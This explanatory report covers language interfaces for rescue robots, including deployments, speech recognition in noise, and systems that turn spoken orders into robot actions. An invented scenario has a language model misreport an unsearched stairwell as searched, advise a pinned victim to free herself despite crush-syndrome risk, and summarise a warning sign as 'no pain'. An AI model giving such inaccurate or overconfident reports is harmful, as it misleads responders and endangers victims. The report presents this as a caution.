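# Language Interfaces for Rescue Robots and the Risks of Machines Speaking to Victims

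## Rescue robots, the people who run them and the people they find

Emergency services send rescue robots into places where people cannot go or should not go first, such as a collapsed building or a leaking chemical plant. Most are drones or ground robots on tracks, wheels or legs. They carry cameras, often thermal ones, and some carry gas sensors, an arm, or a microphone and loudspeaker. A language interface lets people work with these robots through ordinary speech or text instead of the usual joysticks, buttons and screens. The operator (the responder who directs and supervises one or more robots) can tell three robots to search a floor and then ask what they found. The same software can talk with people the robots find. Recent interfaces use language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that read and produce language.

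### Robots at work in 2026

In July 2026, when damage to a Manhattan high-rise raised fears of a collapse, New York's fire department (FDNY) sent small drones ahead of its people, *Flying* magazine reported. *FDNY Explores Convergence of Robotics for Public Safety Operations* (McNabb, 2026) covers two earlier incidents that Captain Mike Leo of the FDNY described at a conference that March. After a chimney collapsed along the side of a building in the Bronx, drones took close-up and thermal images of the damage. At a leak in a 24-inch steam main near Grand Central, the department used drones and a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, which carried thermal and environmental sensors to the leak. The data showed where the leak was, and repair crews could order the right parts.

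Ground robots still rarely do such jobs. WABC's *How FDNY is using robots in firefighting* (February 2026) counted only one emergency for the department's two robot dogs since their introduction in 2022. Either the steam leak happened in the few weeks after that report or the count missed it. The emergency it counted was a garage collapse in lower Manhattan in 2023. Commanders pulled firefighters out because the building was still coming down, and sent in a robot dog and drones, according to West Side Spirit's *FDNY Used Dalmatian Robo Dog, Drones to Gather Info*. Newsday reported that a firefighter steered the dog from the sidewalk.

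Other services use heavier machines. The Los Angeles Fire Department (LAFD) says its tracked firefighting robot can pump 2,500 gallons of water a minute while its operator uses a controller with a video feed. Kyiv's rescue service has had a robotics and drone team since 2025, which responds to missile and drone strikes. In UNITED24 Media's *5 Robots That Help Save Your Life After a Russian Strike*, the team's head, Inna Kovtun, calls robots "a support tool" and doubts that they will ever replace people.

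In many disasters there are hardly any machines. Nearly a week after two earthquakes hit Venezuela in June 2026, survivors were digging through rubble by hand while a government excavator stood idle for lack of gasoline, as Saltman, Soares and Araujo reported in *Venezuelans scour collapsed buildings by hand while government machinery stands unused* (2026). In October, three drones were added to the search for victims in La Guaira, on the Venezuelan coast, to mark 2,500 points in the rubble, León reported in *Sistema de drones apoya con la búsqueda de víctimas en La Guaira* (2026).

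### Who is driving

The robots in the New York garage and on the Los Angeles fireground are teleoperated, meaning a person watches the video and controls the machine remotely. Autonomy, where the robot chooses its own route or actions, has advanced further in searching than in rescuing. In *Collaborative Multi-Robot Systems for Search and Rescue*, Peña Queralta, Taipalmaa and colleagues (2020) judged that full autonomy was possible for the search but the rescue still needed human operators. They added that most results on autonomous teams came from simulations or simplified scenarios.

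A recent field report shows why rescuers may leave capable software unused. After a fire at a German chemical plant in November 2024, an explosive gas had collected in a damaged reactor, and someone had to open a valve beside it so that an inert gas could flow in. Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from the Field*, describe how a task force opened the valve with a tracked robot from more than 200 metres away. Their group had already built a sensor and computing module that could map a site and assist the driver. But the module needed Wi-Fi, which nobody could set up over that distance in time, and its housing could not withstand the corrosive air. So the team removed it and drove the robot using the manufacturer's radio and three camera views. The robot took about ten minutes to cover a short distance to the valve. A member of the plant's crisis team stood by the operators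 and identified the right reactor in the camera images. A drone meant to give them a second view indoors had to turn back when its radio signal failed.

Robin Murphy, who helped found disaster robotics in the 1990s, thinks full autonomy was the wrong target. She told Donaldson in *Rescue bots* that her field first assumed all its robots would be autonomous, then learned that disasters vary too much for that. She prefers an arrangement like a horse and rider, in which the robot finds its own footing in the debris and the operator can tell it to stop, back up or give a better view. Spoken orders would suit this arrangement well.

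### The people behind one robot

The incident commander runs the whole response and doesn't normally operate a robot. Information reaches the commander through a chain of people. In the FDNY team McNabb describes, an operator controls the robot, an assistant monitors safety and a data specialist manages the feeds. An officer interprets the incoming information and passes it to the commander. Everyone in the chain can ask the person below them what a statement is based on.

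Much of the communication is by radio, where people address each other by role. The dataset *radr intents* collects German radio dialogue from robot-assisted disaster response, in which a typical turn is "RobLW an Zugführer, kommen" ("robotics command vehicle to platoon leader, over"). Such calls and their replies make up a third of all turns. Another 37.5% give information and 9% request it, such as the reconnaissance result from the east side of the building. Responders also repeat orders back to confirm them. This takes airtime, but it lets everyone know who has spoken to whom and whether the message arrived.

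Deaths among people still trapped rise steeply 48 to 72 hours after a disaster, according to earlier work cited in *Human swarm interaction using plays, audibles, and a virtual spokesperson* (Chaffey, Artstein and colleagues, 2020). Murphy says a robot crew has about 20 minutes to get its machine running, often after long travel and little sleep. Once someone is found, getting them out takes ten hours on average, by her account, and engineers need the robot's sensor feeds to plan the rescue.

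Adding robots means adding people. Chaffey and colleagues cite a ratio of two humans to one robot in rescue work. Three robots would then need six people, plus someone to combine three partial pictures into one. They would all share radio channels, where heavy traffic already causes delays and misunderstandings, as *Using Affect as a Communication Modality to Improve Human-Robot Communication* (2022) notes. Giving all three robots to one operator would shift the work to that person. In older research that Chaffey and colleagues cite, performance fell once a person had to coordinate the decisions of more than 8 to 12 robots, even though the robots did part of the work themselves. *ASAP-MO* (2025) describes pure teleoperation of a mixed fleet as beyond human capabilities. Some researchers therefore try to improve how several operators share the work. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative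 Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) has operators jointly control one ground robot and one drone in a simulated nuclear disaster. Language interfaces instead let one person state a goal, which software divides among the robots.

### Talking to robots before language models

The idea of instructing rescue robots in ordinary language predates the models that now make it practical. In *Task-based Evaluation for Improving Natural Language Understanding in Human-Robot Rescue Teams*, Yazdani, Scheutz and Beetz begin with a mountain rescue leader who tells a robot, "Go behind that tree. It is the tallest". To act on this, the robot must link the words to a particular place, object or action represented in its system, a process called grounding. To find out how people phrase such orders, the researchers showed 69 non-experts pictures of a mountainside with an avalanche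 and had them type instructions for a human team.

Between 36 and 40 of the participants identified landmarks by size or shape, such as "huge tree". But 48 also used loose expressions such as "there" for whole areas, and only about 22 warned of hazards on the way. The rest apparently expected the team to notice an avalanche without help. The researchers' software used rules to turn sentences into structured commands. For example, "Go across the snow pack to the peak" became a movement with a direction, a region to cross and an end point. Such rules work for the sentence patterns their builders foresaw, but they also have to fill in the details that speakers omit, which the study suggests are numerous.

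Chaffey and colleagues simulated a group of robots rather than one. In their simulation, a wildfire approaches a small town, and a participant uses ten drones and one rescue vehicle to evacuate five households or groups. The participant talks to a "spokesperson", an animated character that represents all the machines. A single order starts a "play", a prepared routine such as searching an area, and the drones divide the area among themselves. The spokesperson also reports what the machines find, suggests actions and talks to residents, some of whom refuse to leave unless the participant persuades them in person.

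Two people in another room, rather than software, interpreted the participants' speech, entered their orders into the simulation and chose the spokesperson's lines. This is a common way to study a system before it exists. The experiment therefore measured how people use such an interface when it understands speech about as well as a human does. The 29 participants who completed two rounds saved an average of 2.1 of the five in the first and 3.0 in the second. Participants who steered drones one by one were too slow and saved few. Those who asked the spokesperson for advice generally did better, but this comes from the experimenters' notes, and more capable participants may have asked more. One participant kept trying to reach residents at coordinates the fire had already overrun, without realising that they were dead.

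### What a language model does

A language model can take over much of the listening and phrasing that those two people did. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, selects a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. In training, a computer adjusts billions of the model's numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation. Because the model was trained on so many ways of saying the same thing, it can handle "check behind the big tree" without a rule for that sentence.

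The procedure never checks a finished sentence against the world. If an operator asks about a room that no robot has entered, "The room is empty" is grammatical, relevant and fairly probable as an answer. Common ways of scoring models make this worse. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so training towards such scores favours guessing. It helps if engineers supply the robots' records and instruct the model to answer only from them. The model can still misread the records or fill a gap in them, and the false sentence will be as fluent as a true one.

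A vision-language model takes images as well as text. It divides an image into small patches, converts each into numbers like those it uses for tokens, and produces a description or an answer in the same step-by-step way. Its training images mostly show intact things in decent light. Lichtenfeld and colleagues point out that burnt and deformed objects rarely appear in the image collections used to train detection software, and expect such software to perform worse after a fire. A vision-language model may have the same problem recognising a person covered in grey dust.

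### Two conversations

A language interface for rescue robots uses the same software for two very different kinds of conversation. In one, responders give robots orders and ask them questions. Responders have training and a shared vocabulary, and they can often check what a robot says by looking at the video or asking a colleague. In the other, robots speak with witnesses and with victims, meaning anyone the disaster endangers. These people may be in pain or frightened, may not share a language with the rescuers, and usually cannot check what they hear.

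For a long time, the second conversation was between two people. *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (2019) calls for a robot to carry sound and video between an operator and a trapped person well enough for a responder to make a basic diagnosis. This is human relay, in which the robot only connects the two people. Researchers have also given robots a role of their own. Survivor Buddy is a robot head built to keep trapped people company, and in the DARPA Triage Challenge, a US military research competition, robots assess casualties.

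An invented case shows what can go wrong. A four-storey apartment building has collapsed. One operator directs three robots by voice through a language model: a drone outside, a tracked robot on the ground floor and a snake-like robot that can crawl into the rubble. A woman lies under the east stairwell with her leg pinned beneath a beam. The tracked robot has looked into the stairwell only from the doorway, where dust hid everything past the first landing. Its log records the location and "persons detected: 0". When the operator asks about the east side, the model answers, "East stairwell searched, nobody found." The operator passes this on to the incident commander, who sends the only free crew to the west wing.

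Two hours later the snake robot reaches the woman, and the model begins to speak with her through the robot's loudspeaker. She asks whether she should try to pull her leg out. The model tells her to free herself if she can and move away from loose debris. This is reasonable advice for many people in a damaged building, but it could kill her. Murphy describes crush syndrome, in which suddenly releasing the pressure on a trapped body causes shock and kidney failure that can be fatal unless rescuers give the right drugs at the right time. The woman also mentions that her leg has stopped hurting. A medic listening in might have recognized this as a warning sign, but the model's summary for the operator reads "conscious, no pain", and the commander ranks her as less urgent.

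## Hearing speech and running language models at a disaster site

Other software has to process the words "my leg has stopped hurting" before a language model can interpret them, correctly or not. The robot's microphone records the woman's voice together with motors, sirens and falling debris. One program tries to separate her voice from the other sounds, another detects whether anyone is speaking, and a speech recogniser turns the sound into text. The system also has to identify which language she is using. The operator's orders go through the same steps, usually from a better microphone. In most designs the language model receives only the text, with no information about which words were doubtful.

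### Picking a voice out of the noise

Engineers compare the power of a voice with the power of the noise around it using the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the voice and the noise are equally powerful. At -10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the voice, and at -30 dB it has a thousand times the power.

Rotor noise makes it hard to detect voices from a drone. For *DroneAudioset*, Gupta, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) fixed two quadcopters to a frame indoors, ran the rotors, and played speech, screams, crying and knocking through a loudspeaker one to nine metres away. The recordings had signal-to-noise ratios from -2.5 dB down to -57 dB. After software had suppressed the rotor noise, a second program classified the remaining sound. The researchers scored this program with F1, which combines the share of real voices found with the share of detections that were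 correct, and has a maximum of 1. The program scored 0.97 on recordings without a drone and 0.87 on the least noisy drone recordings, but only about 0.3 on those below -30 dB.

The software was far worse at recognising knocking and clapping. Even in the least noisy drone recordings, the score stayed below 0.3, and the software labelled many of these sounds as silence. The noise suppressors were trained on speech and tended to remove everything else. This matters in a collapse because a person who can't shout may still be able to bang on a pipe.

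Gupta and colleagues recommend mounting microphones above the drone, where the propellers create less wind, keeping them half a metre away, and slowing the propellers to listen. Using several microphones also helps, because software can compare when a sound reaches each one and favour sound from a single direction. Wu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Egonoise Resilient Source Localization and Speech Enhancement for Drones*, combined a ring of six microphones with a neural network. Their system outperformed four other methods at noise levels down to -30 dB.

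Detecting that a person is there is easier than understanding them, but it is still unreliable. In *Real-Validated UAV Audition Under Rotor Ego-Noise for Low-False-Alarm Human Detection*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on four-second clips from the same drone recordings, leaving out human sounds too faint to reasonably expect anyone to hear. Their chosen detector caught 56% of the remaining human sounds when they allowed false alarms on 5% of the clips without human sounds. If it judged a new clip every four seconds, it would raise a false alarm about every 80 seconds. They also found that results on artificially mixed sound were a poor guide to performance on real recordings. One detector looked competitive on the mixtures but did little better than chance on the real recordings.

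That finding is a reason for caution about the best-known demonstration of 2026. In August, Mitsubishi Electric (2026) announced TUSS, a sound-separation model it developed with its research laboratory in Massachusetts. The user specifies which kinds of sound to extract, such as speech or machinery, and one model does the work that used to need several. *Task-Aware Unified Source Separation* (Saijo, Ebbers and colleagues, 2025) explains that the instructions are learned prompts, which change how the model divides up a recording.

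At the CEATEC technology fair in Japan in October, a Mitsubishi Electric representative played a recording that simulated an earthquake site, with two voices buried under other noise. According to Ubergizmo's *Mitsubishi Electric’s New AI Helps Rescue Robots Hear Survivors After Disasters* (2026), TUSS separated the voices using sound from a single microphone and made them easier to understand. Despite that headline, the company described the use on rescue robots as a vision, and it plans to deploy the system first in its own factories in 2027. Neither the announcement nor the press coverage gives figures for how often the system misses a voice or extracts one that isn't there.

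Cleaning up speech can make it more pleasant for people but harder for a machine to recognise, because it leaves small distortions that listeners ignore but that may cause recognition errors. Mitsui, Aihara and colleagues (2026) therefore gave TUSS a separate setting for speech recognition in *Downstream-Task-Aware Unified Source Separation*. A rescue robot would need one version of the audio for the recogniser and another for the medic listening in, and it should also keep the original recording.

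### One wrong word

The usual measure of a transcript is the word error rate. A person writes down what the speaker really said, and software counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I), then divides by the number of words in the correct version (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate doesn't measure how serious a mistake is. If the operator says "do not enter the east stairwell" and the recogniser writes "do now enter the east stairwell", one wrong word in six reverses the order, at an error rate of 17%. If a victim says "I can't feel my legs" and the transcript reads "I can feel my legs", the rate is 20% and a medic has lost a sign of serious injury. The robot still stops if "please could you stop the robot now" is transcribed as "stop robot", even though five of the seven words are missing, an error rate of 71%.

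Word error rate can't show whether a transcript keeps the speaker's meaning. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) criticises a popular online ranking of speech recognisers for reporting only word error rate and speed. For rescue work, it would be more useful to count errors in negations, numbers, places, body parts and yes-or-no answers separately.

### How often recognisers get it wrong

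With good sound, recognisers are now very accurate. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, recorded people reading English sentences and then simulated how they would sound across a furnished room with various amounts of noise. The 15 leading systems averaged these error rates:

| Condition | Signal-to-noise ratio | Mean word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech, close to the microphone | – | 4.4% |
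| Across a room, little noise | 14 dB or more | 10.1% |
| Across a room, moderate noise | 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% |
| Across a room, heavy noise | -2 to 6 dB | 41.3% |

On clean recordings, the systems all had similar error rates, between 3.8% and 5.4%. In heavy noise, the rates ranged from 28% to 57%. Scores on clean speech are therefore almost no help to a service choosing a recogniser. The heaviest noise in this test was also only about as severe as the mildest in the drone recordings of Gupta and colleagues. A drone that hovers near a victim and tries to transcribe their speech is working in worse conditions than those in which the best systems already got two words in five wrong.

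Thirteen of the 15 speakers in the same test were not native English speakers, so the 4.4% suggests that leading systems cope well with many accents in careful speech. But the researchers had first discarded 26% of the recordings for mispronunciations, stumbles and other defects, and they did not compare accents.

Victims will stumble and break off, and speech recognisers make mistakes even when people read from a script. In *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services*, a 2025 study of software for emergency calls, four volunteers read aloud invented conversations between medics and bystanders. In one example, the recogniser transcribed the ordinary words correctly but got both symptoms wrong, changing "shortness of breath" to "shown up of breath" and "ards", a severe lung condition, to "arts". A language model trained on such mistakes restored both terms.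 GPT-4o, without that training, recovered the exact symptoms less than 40% of the time and gave different answers to the same request. These repairs are useful, but the operator should see the original words beside them, because a model that can correct "arts" to "ards" can also make that change when the speaker was talking about art.

None of these transcription tests used people who were frightened, injured or struggling to breathe, so their error rates are probably optimistic for victims.

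For languages other than English, the tests that come closest to robot control are small. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Real-Time UAV Control* (2025) describes a toy-sized drone that takes spoken orders in English and Arabic. Two speech recognisers, each 40 to 50 megabytes, process every order in parallel. The system compares their confidence and the script of their output, and a language model then decides which language the speaker used. Accuracy was about 95% on commands shorter than two seconds. Running every recogniser in parallel gets harder as languages are added, and a wrong choice produces text in a language the person never spoke. Arabic also has far more recorded speech for training than most languages. A rescue service would have to test speech recognition in the languages and dialects of its own district before a disaster.

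Operators have an easier task because they can wear a headset and learn which phrases work. In *AI-Powered Auditory Control and Augmented Reality Interfaces for UAVs*, Gehlen, Schmitz-Hübsch and colleagues (2025) tested a drone-control system that matched freely worded requests to six commands, such as "search" and "return". It got 595 of 600 right, but the voices were computer-generated and the researchers reported no test in noise.

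Emergency radio reduces that advantage. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*, Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025) damaged recordings as a bad radio channel would and asked listeners to write down number plates spelled in the radio alphabet. The 29 human listeners did better than OpenAI's Whisper and Google's recogniser, especially when the errors came in long bursts. It therefore makes sense to transcribe an order at the operator's microphone, before the radio compresses and damages the sound.

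Some newer models process speech directly, without a transcript. They may pick up a tone of voice that text loses, but noise can reduce their accuracy more. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) measured how much accuracy fell when a crowd of voices was as loud as the speaker. The drop was 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points when Whisper transcribed the speech for a language model, and 3.9 to 12.7 points on two tasks when models processed the sound directly. Transcribing first also leaves a transcript that a person can check.

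### Words nobody said

Speech recognisers sometimes produce fluent sentences when nobody has spoken. Many generate text one token at a time, as a language model does, but use the audio as well. To leave a recording without speech blank, such a recogniser must output a special end marker before any word. In *The Null Token Knows*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) found that the marker's score often distinguished noise from speech, but some word still scored higher, so the recogniser output that word.

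A small version of Whisper produced words for 96% of 630 clips of silence, noise and music. Larger versions were not reliably better. Other current systems make this mistake less often, but still too often. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, found that three recent recognisers wrote text for 25% to 29% of noise-only files, compared with 4.5% for the researchers' own model. Word error rate can't measure this failure because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero when nobody has spoken.

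The words that speech recognisers invent are often short and plausible. For *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), people marked the words that seven leading recognisers invented when transcribing difficult clips from business calls. All seven invented "okay" and "thank you", and six invented "yes". These errors do little harm in a business call, but if a robot asks a casualty "Can you breathe?" and its recogniser transcribes the sound of shifting debris as "yes", the casualty could be given a lower priority. Automatic checks for invented words are weak, and the best one tested had an F1 score of 0.56 out of 1.

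The standard defence against invented text is a voice detector in front of the recogniser. The simplest kind measures loudness and passes on anything above a threshold, as the English–Arabic drone did. That works in a quiet room, but rotors are loud and an injured person's voice may be faint. Trained detectors look for the patterns of speech instead. In tests by Borodin and colleagues, one trained detector cut the share of no-speech clips for which the recogniser invented text from 96% to 1.3%, at a setting that rejected up to 10% of real speech. Retraining the end marker cut the share to 0.2% but blanked out 68% of real speech.

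The speech detector needs different settings for operators and victims. It should be strict with operators, because they can repeat a missed order, while a falsely detected order might move a robot. A victim may manage only one faint word, so the system should keep every doubtful sound and pass it to a person as "possible speech" with the recording attached, without turning it into an answer. The recogniser can't determine what a casualty's silence means, because that is a medical question.

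### Cloud, command post or robot

The strongest language models run in the cloud, in distant data centres. The English–Arabic drone recognised speech and checked safety limits locally but sent the text to a cloud model. It took 300 to 500 milliseconds to act on an order in tests with a working internet connection and the drone on the same bench. After an earthquake the connection may be slow, crowded or gone, and the delay then has no upper limit.

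A server in a vehicle at the command post (an "edge server") can work without an internet connection. The emergency-call software ran a language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a server with three graphics processors. Each processor is rated at up to 165 watts, so the three can draw about 500 watts. A generator can supply that much power, but a small robot can't. The HEROIC system for questioning robot teams also runs its models locally. A local server still needs a radio link to every robot.

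A model running on the robot needs no communications link, but it has to share the robot's battery and fit in a small memory. Stored at two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes and a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140. Small speech recognisers fit easily, but they are the least suited to the noise at a disaster site. Saini and colleagues found that heavily compressed recognisers kept up with the others on clean speech but fell furthest behind in heavy noise. The smallest versions of Whisper inserted so many invented words that their error rates passed 100%.

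| | Cloud | Command-post server | On the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Strongest models, best with unclear orders | Mid-sized models, which can be trained for rescue terms | Small recognisers and a limited set of tasks |
| Delay | Under a second on a good connection, unlimited on a bad one | Short, if the local radio works | Shortest for small models |
| Power | Little at the site | Hundreds of watts | Drawn from the robot's battery |
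| Needs | Internet and a link to the robot | A link to the robot | No link for tasks already loaded |

These options can work together. The command post can interpret orders and use the cloud, when available, for hard cases, while each robot keeps enough software to finish or abandon its task safely.

Mesh radio makes the local link more robust. Each robot or relay box passes on messages for the others, so the snake robot under the apartment building could reach the command post through the tracked robot in the doorway. Every relay adds some delay and uses airtime, and if the tracked robot drives away, the snake robot may be cut off. A mesh connects only devices at the site, so a cloud model would still need a satellite or other connection to the outside.

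Sending text instead of audio saves airtime. Two seconds of uncompressed speech at the quality recognisers normally use take up 64,000 bytes, while the text "my leg has stopped hurting" takes up 26. The robot could send the transcript at once and the recording when the link allows, so that a medic can check one against the other.

### Putting a team's orders into a tiny neural network

In *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language*, Sebastián, Pfitzer and colleagues (2025) ran the large model before the mission instead of during it. They gave it descriptions of many team tasks, and it turned each one into a finite automaton, which is a set of stages and the events that lead from one stage to the next. For "find the blue flag, spot the switch, and head for the target", seeing blue ends the first stage and reaching the switch ends the second.

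The researchers then trained a small neural network to keep track of the stages. At each moment it computes

x(now) = f(x(before), event; command)

where x is the network's memory of where it is in the task and the command is the order converted to numbers. If the robot loses the flag, that event takes the memory back to the search stage. A second network uses this memory, together with observations from the robot and its neighbours, to choose the next movement. Every robot carries its own copy of both, so none of them has to ask a central computer what to do next.

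In a simulated rescue, two scout robots had to find two casualties, and two carriers had to lift each casualty together. With the stage-tracking network, which had only 160,000 parameters, the team succeeded in every run when it had 800 time steps and in 30% to 65% of runs when it had 250, depending on the order given. A language model with 70 billion parameters, which directed the robots live and received an update every 20 steps, never succeeded. It gave sensible search orders but couldn't synchronize the two carriers. Large models may be poorly suited to live coordination in particular, since another large model had done well at breaking down the tasks in advance.

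The small network also tolerated some missing information. Randomly removing 20% of the event signals lowered success within 250 steps from 50% to 42.5%. New wordings of the same orders made no difference on average. But very strange wording could put a robot in the wrong stage, and the network had no way to reject an order it couldn't interpret. An operator should confirm which task the robots have loaded while the link still works.

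The physical tests were much easier than a rescue. Three small wheeled robots fetched a virtual flag in eight runs. The researchers disrupted six of the runs, for example by having a person move the robots. The team recovered, although it followed its paths poorly under the most extreme disturbance. A motion-capture system gave each robot its position, which wouldn't be possible in a collapsed building. A separate computer processed the order and sent it over Wi-Fi, and the researchers never cut that link. The study shows that robots can carry out a familiar team task without a large model on board, but leaves open whether they can understand a new order underground.

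### When the link drops

Links fail in the field, as they did for the drone at the German chemical plant. The robot's next action should depend on what it was doing when the link failed, so the operator and the software should have a plan in place before the task begins. The English–Arabic drone hovers when a command fails and lands when its battery runs low. Hovering is reasonable in an empty room, but the noise drowns out the voice of a nearby victim. A tracked robot can usually stop, unless it is under a loose beam or carrying someone.

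A safer order therefore includes limits and a stopping point, such as "Search the ground floor, don't touch anything, and return to the doorway at 14:40 or if contact is lost for two minutes." Without a link, the robot may finish steps the operator has already approved if its own sensors show they are still safe, but it shouldn't begin a new kind of task. It should record what it sees, with times and places, and return to the last spot where it had a signal if the route is still open.

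The screen at the command post should show when each robot last reported. The status of any area a robot was due to search after that is unknown, and the language model must not describe the area as empty. When a lost link returns, the system should discard any orders still waiting to be sent, because an order such as "Enter the stairwell" may have been sensible before an aftershock but not after it. The operator can give the order again if it is still sensible.

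An interrupted conversation needs more care because the victim can't see what has happened, and half a sentence can be dangerous. If a medic says "don't pull your leg out" and the first word is lost, the victim hears the opposite instruction. Where a short delay is acceptable, the robot should play safety instructions only after the complete message has arrived. When a medic is speaking live, they should ask the victim to repeat important instructions back.

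If contact is lost, the robot should tell her so in a short message stored in her language: "I have lost contact with the rescue team. I am trying to reach them again." It should not add that the team knows where she is unless the command post has confirmed receiving her location. The on-board model must not take over from the medic in the same voice, since she would think a person was still answering. The rescue service has to decide in advance whether the model should answer her medical questions when no human can be reached. The robot can keep recording while the link is down, and the medic should receive what she said during that time before speaking to her again.

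## Turning a spoken order into robot actions

While the link is up, the operator's words reach the language model as text. Suppose a fire has broken out in a ground-floor flat of the collapsed apartment building, and the operator says, "Search the east side, keep clear of the fire." The operator hasn't specified which robots should go, where the east side ends or how far from the fire they should stay. Software has to settle these questions before any robot moves. A mistake in any of them can send a robot to the wrong place or leave out a place that should be searched.

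### From an order to a moving robot

NAMUR, a research project in Denmark, has built a system that turns spoken orders into robot actions for search and rescue and firefighting. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's five "agents", each a language model with its own instructions. Some can also call ordinary software for jobs such as measuring distances.

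The Coordinator agent receives the order and works out what the operator wants. It helps to record the answer as a form instead of another sentence. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes LLM-CRF, a drone system that Ji, Hu and colleagues tested with human operators. LLM-CRF fills in the type of task, the target, the priority, the constraints and the area. For this order, the task is a search for people, the area is the east side and the constraint is to avoid the fire. The operator gave no priority, and software can detect the empty field and ask. *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language* (De Cubber and Doroftei, 2026) proposes a stricter rule: the system would accept only task types from a preset list and add no assumptions that the operator didn't state. The paper presents a concept, without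 test results.

The next step is grounding, which means matching the words of the order to real places and objects. NAMUR's Spatial agent has a map of named features, with the live positions of the drones and of responders who carry trackers. It can look up a phrase such as "the eastern tree line" and have map software calculate the distances, so the language model doesn't do the geometry. "The east side" is harder to ground because it could mean the east wing, the outer wall or the car park beyond it. If nobody has put the fire on the map, the system can't work out what to keep clear of.

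Camera images might fill such gaps, but they can also make a model less accurate. Ogbadu, Lukin and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounded Instruction Understanding with Large Language Models*, used recordings of people instructing a robot in disaster scenarios while hidden humans played the robot's part. They matched over 11,000 camera frames with the instructions and the robot's actions. Given only the text, GPT-4 classified the instructions more accurately than an older type of neural network. When the researchers added the images, GPT-4's accuracy fell, and it often gave vague answers or invented things. Newer models may well do better, but a rescue service should test whether images help before relying on them.

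When the system can't match a phrase to an object or place, it should tell the operator. *Enabling Novel Mission Operations and Interactions with ROSA* (Royce, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a language interface from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In a laboratory, a user told a snake-like robot to move toward "the rock in the corner". The interface had no way to locate the rock, so it replied that it couldn't move toward a specific object and asked for coordinates. The user supplied them, the robot went there, and the interface reported a heading error of about 0.3 degrees. An operator at a collapsed building won't know the coordinates of a stairwell, so a tap on a map would be a more practical fallback.

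The Coordinator also splits the order into subtasks. The drone might map the fire and photograph the outer wall, the tracked robot might search the ground-floor corridor and the stairwell, and the snake robot might enter the rubble below. Some subtasks have to wait for others. For example, the snake robot shouldn't go in until the drone has mapped how far the fire extends.

In NAMUR, the Swarm agent then picks suitable drones based on availability and the situation. Other systems describe each robot's strengths to the language model. The missions in *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence* (2025) include inspecting a chemical barrel and delivering a containment package. For these missions, the system tells the model that a four-legged Spot is the fastest robot and that a wheeled Husky carries the package.

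A third possibility is to leave the assignment to a conventional optimiser, as Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation*, do for ground robots. The optimiser minimises

total time = sum of C(robot, subtask) × x(robot, subtask)

where C is the time the robot needs to reach and finish the subtask, and x is 1 if it gets the subtask and 0 if not. If the tracked robot needs 2 minutes for the corridor and 9 for the rubble, and the snake robot needs 6 and 4, the best assignment takes 2 + 4 = 6 minutes and the reverse takes 15. A robot that can't do a subtask at all has an infinite C, so the optimiser never picks it.

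Ordinary software can reject many bad plans before a person sees them. In Mendoza and colleagues' system, the software checks that every action exists and has the right inputs, that every place is on the map and that no two subtasks are waiting for each other. It sends a rejected plan back to the language model with the reason. De Cubber and Doroftei would also check that drones keep their distance from each other, stay out of no-fly areas and have the right equipment.

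The instruction to keep clear of the fire needs a similar check. Suppose the rescue service has defined "keep clear" as staying at least 10 metres away, and the software finds that the tracked robot can then reach the stairwell doorway but not the stairs. The operator needs to know that the robot can only look into the stairwell from the doorway, not search it.

In preview and approval, the system shows the operator its planned actions and waits for consent. In NAMUR, every request from the Swarm agent has to pass this stage. A useful preview would read, "Tracked robot: view east stairwell from doorway only. Stairs are within 10 metres of fire." The operator could then accept a partial search, allow a closer approach or send the snake robot by another route.

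After approval, the Swarm agent sends the coordinates and the chosen robots' identifiers to conventional planning and flight-control software, which works out the movements. The Summarizer agent then writes a short account of what the system did. The Coordinator uses these accounts to interpret later orders, for example to work out which drone "it" means. If the Summarizer wrongly records "East stairwell searched" and the operator then orders the robots to search the rest of the building, the Coordinator will leave the stairwell out. The fifth agent, Events, handles timed orders such as "Return all drones to base at 18:00."

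The project has used this design to control drones and ground vehicles live, with spoken orders for the ground vehicles. A team including Jarabo-Peñas also deployed a voice-commanded ground vehicle for rescue logistics in 2025. These demonstrations show that the chain can work with real machines, but Merritt and colleagues don't report how often the system misunderstood an order or how many bad plans the operators caught.

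### Tools, solvers and learned behaviour

NAMUR and ROSA let the language model choose from a fixed set of tools. A tool is a small program that does one thing, such as making a robot stand up, turning a camera or reading a battery level. In ROSA, the model picks a tool, the software runs it, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. When a user asked for a 360-degree view from a camera with a 90-degree field of view, ROSA took four pictures with a turn between them.

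The advantage is that the robot can do only what the tools allow. Developers can check the inputs to each tool and block access to critical parts of the robot. Written instructions to the model are a weaker safeguard. Royce and colleagues found that contradictory or ambiguous instructions made ROSA behave inconsistently, and they describe such instructions as heuristics rather than firm rules. A limit such as "never go within 10 metres of the fire" therefore belongs in the movement tool, where no wording of an order can override it. The model can still give a safe tool the wrong input, such as the wrong stairwell.

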